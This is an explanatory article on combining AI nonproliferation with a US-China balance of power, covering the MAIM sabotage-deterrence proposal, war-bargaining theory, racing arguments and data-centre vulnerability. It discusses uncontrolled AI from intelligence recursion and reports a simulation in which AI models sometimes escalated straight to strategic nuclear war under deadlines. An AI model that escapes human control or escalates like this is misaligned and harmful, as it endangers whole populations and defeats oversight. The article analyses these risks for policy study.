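# Nonproliferation and a balance of power among AI superpowers as joint strategies for superintelligence

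## What are the two strategies, and who proposed them?

Nonproliferation and a balance of power are two policies that some strategists want governments to pursue together as AI advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nonproliferation means preventing the spread of dangerous AI and of the chips and knowledge used to build it. A balance of power is a distribution of capability in which no state can impose its will on its rivals. The balance here is among the leading AI powers, the states that can build the most capable AI themselves, currently the United States and China.

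Balance-of-power thinking is centuries old, and states combined it with nonproliferation during the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied both strategies to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known version of the proposal. They fear that a race between great powers could end in war or in an AI that nobody controls. They also fear that if AIs skilled at hacking and virology became widespread, a small group could do damage that once required a state.

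### Superintelligence and the route to it

Superintelligence would be much more capable than artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's lead author, explained the difference in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). AGI usually means an AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person, though people keep changing the definition. A superintelligence would far outclass all the world's experts at virtually everything, including weapons research, AI research and running a business.

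Hendrycks added that such broad terms can mislead because AI progress is uneven, and that it is often more useful to ask when an AI becomes capable of a particular dangerous task. This matters for the two strategies because different capabilities trigger them. An AI with expert skill in virology is a proliferation problem as soon as it exists, since terrorists could use it, but Hendrycks thought it would give one superpower little reason to sabotage another. An AI that could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines would give a superpower more reason to do so.

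Building any of these systems takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Developers use it to train a model, adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step until it performs well, and they use more each time the finished model runs. The learned numbers are called the model weights. They are stored as a very large computer file, and whoever holds the file can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards, without paying to train it again. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Chips are easier to track than files because they are physical goods made in a small number of factories, and a government can at least try to count them.

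Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research that relies on this ability, with a population of AIs designing its successors. Today, human researchers do this work with help from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and whose owner runs 10,000 copies of it around the clock.

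That would amount to the labour of a million researchers. By comparison, Hendrycks said in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had perhaps 200 researchers at the time. Progress would not rise in proportion, because experiments compete for the same chips and some take time. But the paper's argument requires only a much smaller speedup. If research ran just ten times faster than today, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. It is an open question whether each generation of AIs would keep speeding up the next or the gains would soon level off.

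Hendrycks traced the worry back to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He also said that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think humans might lose control of such a process.

### The two nuclear precedents

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted roughly four years, according to *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in Time that accompanied the paper. It ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Over the following decades both countries built forces that could survive a surprise attack, with missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. The result was mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so starting a nuclear war amounts to suicide. The two governments even limited their own missile defences, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile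 Treaty of 1972, because an effective defence might have tempted the country that had it to strike first and expect to survive the retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "strategic monopoly", in which one state has AI so superior that even nuclear-armed rivals are at its mercy. MAD makes this hard to achieve, because those rivals could still retaliate with their missiles. In the interview, Hendrycks suggested that AI might overcome this obstacle by making the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, tracking mobile launchers on land, or designing a missile defence good enough to blunt retaliation. He argued that anyone who expects deterrence to survive superintelligence is betting that extra intelligence has few such breakthroughs left to find. This is a fair challenge, but it is not evidence that any of these technologies will work, so the case for alarm rests on a possibility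 that no government could comfortably rule out.

Rivals have reason for alarm when a state tries to build superintelligence, because that state may gain a strategic monopoly if it keeps control and will endanger every state if it doesn't. The paper therefore proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any AI project that threatened either outcome. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely as an allusion to MAD and that the two situations differ in many ways.

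The other precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states and forbids them to pass the weapons on. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, in exchange for promises from the five. Nearly every country belongs, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

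The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together while their missiles were aimed at each other. This is probably the most encouraging nuclear precedent for combining nonproliferation with a balance of power in AI, because rivals who could agree on little else shared an interest in limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and its authors

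The paper appeared in March 2025, in a short version for general readers and a longer "expert version". Hendrycks said the timing was right because new "reasoning" models were improving quickly at software engineering and science, and because China had come much closer to the United States, so a plan that assumed a long American lead no longer looked safe. DeepSeek R1, a strong Chinese model, had come out that January.

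Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and in 2025 he was also an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. In October 2026 he said that China's lag behind the US in AI had shrunk to about six months, from one to two years not long before, according to a short Chinese-language report in China Daily, *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He also said that the rivalry is not zero-sum and that China is not America's enemy. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that message, but a six-month gap would fit the paper's premise that neither side can count on a commanding lead.

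Alexandr Wang has changed jobs since co-authoring the plan. In March 2025 he ran Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data for AI developers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, then invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, and Wang now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026). His new job conflicts less than it might seem with a plan to deter bids for superintelligence, because the plan limits states and their most destabilising projects and asks little of companies like Meta. Hendrycks said in 2025 that he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily and assumed they would go as fast as they could.

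The strategy has three parts, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises for non-specialists:

- **Deterrence** is MAIM, together with measures to keep it stable, such as clear rules for escalation and data centres built away from cities.
- **Nonproliferation** covers tracking high-end chips and stopping their smuggling, guarding model weights against theft, and having developers build in safeguards against malicious use. The newsletter likens the safeguards to the checks that DNA-synthesis firms run to block orders for dangerous pathogens.
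- **Competitiveness** means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, making advanced chips at home so that an invasion of Taiwan would not cut off the supply, writing legal rules for AI agents, and limiting the political disruption that automation may bring.

Competitiveness gets less attention than the other parts in debates about the paper, but the balance of power depends on it. A country that fell far behind in AI, or lost its supply of chips in a war over Taiwan, could do little to check the power of its rivals.

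### The strategies it rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues call their own position the Multipolar Strategy, and they set it against three alternatives.

The hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Companies would not have to test for weapons-related abilities, chipmakers could sell to any customer, and American firms would keep publishing the weights of powerful models. Its supporters expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it as an unserious answer to a national security problem, mainly because it would arm terrorists along with everyone else. Their criticism addresses the purest form of the strategy. A government could also leave its developers alone but control chip exports, and that mixture has no obvious place in their classification.

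Under the voluntary moratorium, the major powers would stop AI development, either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous ability such as autonomous hacking. The objection is that armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so it would continue too.

Hendrycks has since moved closer to supporting a halt. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that, at a New York conference in November 2026, he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The moderator said that Hendrycks had stopped advising AI companies only hours earlier. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink,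 objected that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state.

Hendrycks now asks for something close to a general halt, which the 2025 paper, with him as lead author, treated as unrealistic. Strictly speaking, he can hold both positions, because the paper argued against a halt that rests on goodwill, not a pause that governments impose on companies. MAIM would work rather like a moratorium on one kind of project, with sabotage as the penalty.

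The monopoly strategy would concentrate development in a single project that aims to dominate. Its best-known form is a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in November 2024. Hendrycks replies that nobody could hide such a project. Satellites would spot a giant data centre in the desert, people would notice several hundred leading researchers disappearing, and China would not wait passively for the result. He accepted the possibility of building superintelligence much later on terms that other states could accept, such as a multilateral project that shares the benefits.

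### Who would be kept out

"Nonproliferation" can be a narrow policy or a very broad one, and the paper aims it mainly at rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Great powers can deter one another because each has much to lose, but a terrorist group may have nothing to retaliate against. Hendrycks compared this to biological and chemical weapons, the "poor man's atom bombs". Superpowers gain little from these weapons and have good reason to cooperate in keeping them from everyone else. On this reading, China is a partner in nonproliferation as well as a target of deterrence.

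A stronger version would exclude most states other than the leading AI powers, whether allied, neutral or hostile. Brazil and France would be excluded along with North Korea. The nuclear precedent is closer to this version than to the paper's own. The Nonproliferation Treaty binds Sweden, Japan and Germany, and much of its purpose was to stop capable, respectable countries like these from building a bomb. Evidence that the treaty worked therefore applies to a broader policy than the one Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang chiefly recommend, and that broader policy requires far more of the countries it excludes.

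The great powers can build the technology whatever others do, so both versions use deterrence to restrain what they choose to do, and nonproliferation to limit what everyone else is able to build.

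## Why seek a balance among the leading powers and not a single winner?

Deterring a bid for dominance makes sense only if the bid would go badly. A state that tries to win outright may bring on the war it hoped to make unnecessary, because its rivals have reason to act before it gets superintelligence. If it alone had superintelligence, nuclear weapons might no longer protect them, and they could not rely on its promises about how it would use its advantage. Whatever its intentions, it would also endanger them if it lost control of the AI. Some influential Americans think an American bid would go well, but rivals would have the same reasons to act against the United States.

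Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its adversaries in most ways, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, but a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. A state with a strategic monopoly could prevent even that. They think of superintelligence more as a way to speed up all military invention than as a weapon, so a state that had it alone could keep searching until it found a way to prevent retaliation.

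The political scientist James Fearon disputed this in 2025, arguing that nuclear powers have countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who report his argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that fear alone could do damage, because a government that thinks its missiles are vulnerable may be quicker to fire them in a crisis.

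Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a different doubt in *Against racing to AGI*. The advantage may depend on the size of the lead, so reaching some level first would not be enough. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also expect a trailing state to stay fairly close by stealing the leader's model weights or training its own models on the outputs of the leader's models. If they are right, a strategic monopoly would be hard to get, and the main danger is a sudden jump like the one an intelligence recursion might produce.

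### Why a promise would not be enough

A leading state's promise to leave its rivals alone may fail even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) explains why. Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so under broad conditions there must be some settlement that both states prefer to fighting. He then asks why they sometimes fail to reach it.

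Fearon gave two explanations for how rational states can end up at war. States have secrets about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about both, so they may not find a settlement that both prefer to war. Or they may find one but be unable to trust each other to keep it, because no higher authority can enforce it. This commitment problem can arise when power is shifting from one state to another.

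In a simplified example, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region, and both value each period at 0.9 times the one before. Holding the whole prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the trailing state fights now, it has a 0.5 probability of winning the whole prize for good and loses 1 from the fighting either way, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

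Suppose the leading state wants peace and offers the trailing state the entire prize today. In later periods the leading state will be stronger and will leave the trailing state only a share p. Those periods are worth 9 in total, so peace is worth at most 1 + 9p to the trailing state. It prefers war, which is worth 4 to it, if it expects p to be below one third. The leading state can't improve the offer, because it has already offered everything it has today and nothing makes it keep a promise about later periods.

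The shift in power does not have to be large. In Fearon's model, the stronger state later takes as much as it can without provoking a war. With the numbers above, the trailing state's share drops below one third once its chance of winning a later war falls from 50% to about 43%. Superintelligence could cause a much larger drop in that chance.

The losses from war matter too. If fighting led to a loss of 4 instead of 1, war would be worth only 1, and the trailing state would gain nothing by it even if it expected no share later. A nuclear exchange would presumably cause far greater losses. The model therefore gives little reason to expect a deliberate all-out war between the United States and China, and more reason to expect a trailing power to try less destructive ways of stopping the leader, such as sabotage.

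In this model, the trailing state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to push hard in the Balkans, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia would be tempted to push anyway. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

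Fearon also suggests that a rising state can limit or share the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let a rival take compensating territory. The theoretical case for a balance is that states that prevent a large shift in power don't have to rely on promises. Powell (2006) later argued that all the commitment problems Fearon described share the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of the commitment problem.

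The nuclear record gives mixed support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people consider preventive attack when a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, but the United States attacked neither country, and both built the bomb.

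### What racing would cost the winner

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating if the assumptions of people who want to race are true. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A racing state would then have to avoid war, loss of control over the AI and a concentration of power at home.

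A China that understood what the United States was building would have reason to attack before the project was complete. China would not have this reason if it had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks, think this would probably fail. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. The American lead would disappear if China could steal the research, and China would have a stronger motive to attack if it couldn't.

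Even if the United States avoided a war, it could still lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to advance too fast for rivals to keep up, and that speed also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Hendrycks and colleagues think an intelligence recursion at full speed would likely result in loss of control. They fear that governments in a race would accept a 10% or greater risk of this. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

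Katzke and Futerman use invented numbers to show how a government could persuade itself to take such a gamble. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they treat Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, they will go ahead. Everyone else would then face a 10% risk that they had no say in, so even a country with no fear of American domination would have a reason to stop the project.

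Finally, a controlled superintelligence would give whoever ran it, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, the same decisive advantage over other Americans, which could make a coup much easier. A race increases this risk because the developers would work quickly and in secret. The risk weakens the argument that the United States should win for the sake of democracy.

This reasoning applies only to people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks AI will strengthen armies gradually can consistently favour staying ahead of China. Katzke and Futerman say that a general technological lead is a different aim from a race to superintelligence.

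Katzke and Futerman also think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Supporters of racing often treat it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The table shows Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs beside those that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing.

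| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The main disagreement is about the value of racing alone. With the trust-dilemma numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. If racing alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, the state would need to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back.

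Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a two-sided race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive lead may never come. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But racing still never does worse than holding back, so their argument also requires that a state's own restraint make its rival less likely to race. That seems plausible, but it depends on how leaders in Beijing and Washington think, which a payoff table can't establish.

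Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't learn to trust each other through repeated dealings, because the first betrayal is fatal. But he thought two states that both truly preferred mutual restraint would have little trouble arranging it. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs, the hardest task is to convince both governments that winning alone would be a disaster.

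### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" in trying to reach superintelligence first: the United States could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They argue that war could start through miscalculation, because AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes or missiles, and current tests are imprecise. Each side could enter a confrontation believing it was stronger, perhaps unaware that the other had already broken into its computer systems. A race would also take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the two sides to do that research together.

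They argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. It has not imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and its public statements and behavior do not suggest that it is trying to get there before the United States. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to other signs that no true race was under way, including low government investment in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many frontier models with open weights.

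This evidence is moderately strong on China's public policy and weak on anything secret. Most of it is secondary and dates from 2025 to April 2026, a long period given how quickly AI changes. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies can also stay close behind American ones without any national plan to overtake them. Still, if China is not racing to build superintelligence, an American crash programme could provoke it to start.

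### The case for an American lead

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for winning in Situational Awareness. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the 20-to-30-year technological lead that a US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's ground forces destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

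He wants democracies to have that lead partly because a dictator could use superintelligence to stay in power forever, with robotic police that would never mutiny and AIs that could check every citizen for signs of dissent. He also thinks a lead would improve safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, which it would not dare to do if it were only two months ahead.

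Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating by building more would have gained either side little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, neither side could feel safe, because the other could gain that lead by cheating.

The point about safety is hard for supporters of a balance to answer. Two equally strong powers that both develop AI as fast as they can are in the tight race that Aschenbrenner fears. A balance reduces the risk of losing control of AI only if something also slows both sides down. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to do this, so their case for a balance depends on showing that the threat would work.

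Aschenbrenner's plan looks weakest in its final step. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal. America would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation. Fearon's model shows the danger of this kind of promise. China would have to trust a country that would soon be too strong for anyone to hold to its word, and it would have to decide just when it had the most reason to strike. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that states would have a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the leader's advantage became permanent.

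Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. They also note that the plan needs a government that will use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

American officials want to keep the lead. "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," President Trump said, in remarks that the New York Times reported in September 2026. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race. But the United States can have better AI than China without having a strategic monopoly, and a balance of power can still exist as long as China can deter the United States. Washington has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions,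 which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. However, China may not be able to tell an American effort to stay ahead from an effort to dominate.

### Are two great powers safer than several?

The number of powers in a balance may matter. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964, and again in his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), that a world with two great powers is more stable than a world with several. Each knows who its main rival is and watches it closely. Neither can rely on others to resist an aggressor, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union each tried to do in the 1930s. Allies matter less, so a great power is less likely to follow one into a war, as Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914. Each side keeps up mainly by building its own strength, which is easier to judge than the loyalty of a coalition.

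Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer replied in 1964 that several powers would have more overlapping interests and less attention to give any one enemy. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a declining power is more dangerous in a two-power world because it has only one rival to defeat. With several powers, it must worry that the others will gain while it fights. The evidence cannot easily settle whether two powers or several are safer, because the Cold War is the only modern example of a two-power system, and nuclear weapons may have done more than the number of powers to prevent a direct war. Waltz's 1979 book also used "stability" mainly to mean that the system lasts, rather than that it is peaceful.

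Fearon argues that the number of great powers can cause war between rational states only by making it harder for them to know each other's strength or to trust each other's commitments. Having only one rival to watch probably makes its strength easier to judge, but it doesn't make promises binding. Waltz also assumed that a power that fell behind could catch up by its own efforts, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. That may be true of AI as it has developed so far, but a successful intelligence recursion could leave the trailing power too little time to catch up.

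### Is there a balance now?

*The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the AI world as "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work large groups of AI chips can do together, and China had 15%. American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese organisations 15 and European organisations three. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, so they are a better guide to the rough scale of the American advantage than to its exact size today.

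The best models seem much closer together. In October 2026, Eric Schmidt estimated that China was about six months behind, though this was one person's judgement. A fivefold gap in compute can coexist with a six-month gap in models because a country can concentrate its chips on a few large training runs, and because copying a known method is easier than inventing it.

The compute gap may matter more in the future. If AIs took over AI research, a country with a fifth of its rival's chips could run only 2,000 AI researchers for every 10,000 equally good ones its rival ran. So even if China is close behind today, it could quickly lose ground.

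For now, though, neither country can impose its will on the other, more because both have nuclear weapons than because they are equal in AI. A balance of power requires that the weaker side can still deter the stronger one from trying to dominate it, not that the two have equal models or equal numbers of chips. The American lead in AI has not removed that ability.

The balance also depends more on private companies than it did in the Cold War. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using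 Claude in operations in Iran. Segal thinks the Communist Party, by contrast, is clearly in command of China's technology companies. A Chinese threat meant to restrain American AI would have to influence private firms as well as the White House.

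## How is the threat of sabotage meant to keep the balance?

MAIM would deter a state from bidding for superintelligence by making the attempt look like a waste of money. Suppose the United States considers handing AI research over to a large number of AIs, in the hope of a strategic monopoly. China would learn of the project, perhaps from spies or satellite images, and could disable it before the AIs got far. American leaders can foresee this, so they don't spend a fortune on the project. Chinese leaders hold back for the same reason, and if everyone reasons well, neither side has to sabotage the other.

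A rival might not notice the project in time or manage to stop it. Even if it probably could, the threat might not deter a state, because the prize is so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 10 and that success would be worth 100 more than holding back. The state should go ahead unless it sees at least a 90% chance that rivals will stop it. If success is worth 1,000, the figure rises to 99%.

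Rivals can reduce the chance of sabotage needed for deterrence by threatening more than the project. If failure also brought a further loss of 40, about a 65% chance of sabotage would deter a state that stood to gain 100. In 1961, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will suffer. MAIM relies mainly on denial, with some punishment in reserve.

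Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the state would have to divert money and time to protecting itself. If rivals threatened only the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the state would also have a reason to choose safer ones.

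The second part of this reply seems stronger. Rehman's objection works if rivals threaten all advanced AI, because a state has nothing left to protect by holding back. If they threaten only recursion, a state that holds back from it keeps the rest of its AI industry.

### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default condition, whether or not anyone chooses it. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or defend. A state could bury one deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage. They also recommend preserving this condition and making it less dangerous, but say they are not calling on anyone to attack.

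The means of sabotage already exist, and perhaps the motive, but the deterrence mostly doesn't yet. Deterrence also requires leaders to expect sabotage, and there is little sign that they do. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was paying attention to the idea. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, Mazarr judged that neither government seemed to be thinking this way. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. Companies that expected a foreign power to wreck the result would probably be quieter about their plans.

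Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by saying that critics often blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, because frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had written about it. That is a good answer if they are right about how states would behave. But if officials in Beijing and Washington would otherwise never have considered sabotage, a public doctrine would add a new danger.

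Hendrycks and Khoja think officials will consider sabotage, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it. This is convincing evidence that states prepare for sabotage, but less convincing evidence that they would carry it out, because armed forces prepare for many attacks that leaders never order.

### The escalation ladder

Sabotage can be anything from a minor nuisance to an act of war, so Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses by severity on an escalation ladder with five rungs. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in 1965 with a ladder of 44 rungs.

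The lowest rung is espionage, which does no damage and lets a state find out whether it has anything to fear. The second is covert sabotage, in which a rival secretly makes a project fail or fall behind. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment around 2010. The third is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project visibly and so also serves as a warning. The fourth is a physical attack on data centres, which Hendrycks called "pretty needless" in the interview with Frazier and colleagues because less violent methods should be enough. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

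Some steps up this ladder are more dangerous than others. Once sabotage is public, the target's leaders face pressure at home to respond. A physical attack is likely to kill people, and a dispute that spreads beyond AI has no obvious limit.

An escalation ladder helps only if both sides understand it. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage the other's AI projects, meaning that each side knows this, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Otherwise a government might mistake a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. They also want states to get better at disabling projects without physical force, so that leaders never have to choose between missiles and doing nothing.

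The two sides would also need some shared idea of what triggers a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line, but they don't think red lines have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" would be useless. Recursion is clearer than "AGI" but much less clear than a blackout, because AI can take over research from humans gradually.

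No shared escalation ladder exists yet. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, lists the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy. It recommends that the United States commit itself to responses such as economic sanctions if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Most of the details would be classified, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. Such a strategy would punish sabotage of American AI, whereas under MAIM each power would accept that its most dangerous projects are open to attack. A government could do both by promising to respond only to attacks on harmless projects, but it and its rival would then have to agree on which projects were harmless.

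It is also doubtful that leaders would escalate one step at a time. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which AI models made the decisions. The models usually escalated in steps, but under a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini sometimes jumped straight from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war. Simulations with AI models are weak evidence about human leaders, but MAIM would give those leaders a deadline too, because they would have to stop a project before it succeeded.

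### Leaving data centres exposed

Under the plan, states would promise each other not to harden their data centres against attack. The reasoning is that a state whose AI project was impossible to sabotage would no longer have to fear the consequences of a bid for dominance. Even a rumour that a rival was hardening its data centres could cause alarm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

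The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*). It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each superpower two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were meant to observe, and they set up a standing commission to deal with suspicions. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree to stay vulnerable and verify each other's compliance.

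The analogy has two weaknesses. The treaty left cities exposed but allowed both countries to protect their weapons, with interceptors around silos and submarines that were hard to find, whereas a ban on hardening would expose the source of power. The ban would also be harder to define and check. Satellites can count interceptors and their radars because they are large objects, but much of a data centre's security consists of software and careful hiring. Companies need good security against ordinary criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want developers to guard model weights from terrorists, so it isn't clear which security measures the ban would forbid.

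It is also discouraging that fear of smaller enemies ended a treaty that had kept two large powers vulnerable to each other. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed the following June. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, he said that it prevented the country from developing defences against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states".

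Something similar could happen with data centres, which became targets in ordinary wars in 2026. In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk to AI* describes both sets of attacks. These attacks, none of which aimed to stop superintelligence, give governments a reason to fortify data centres that is unrelated to the rivalry between the United States and China.

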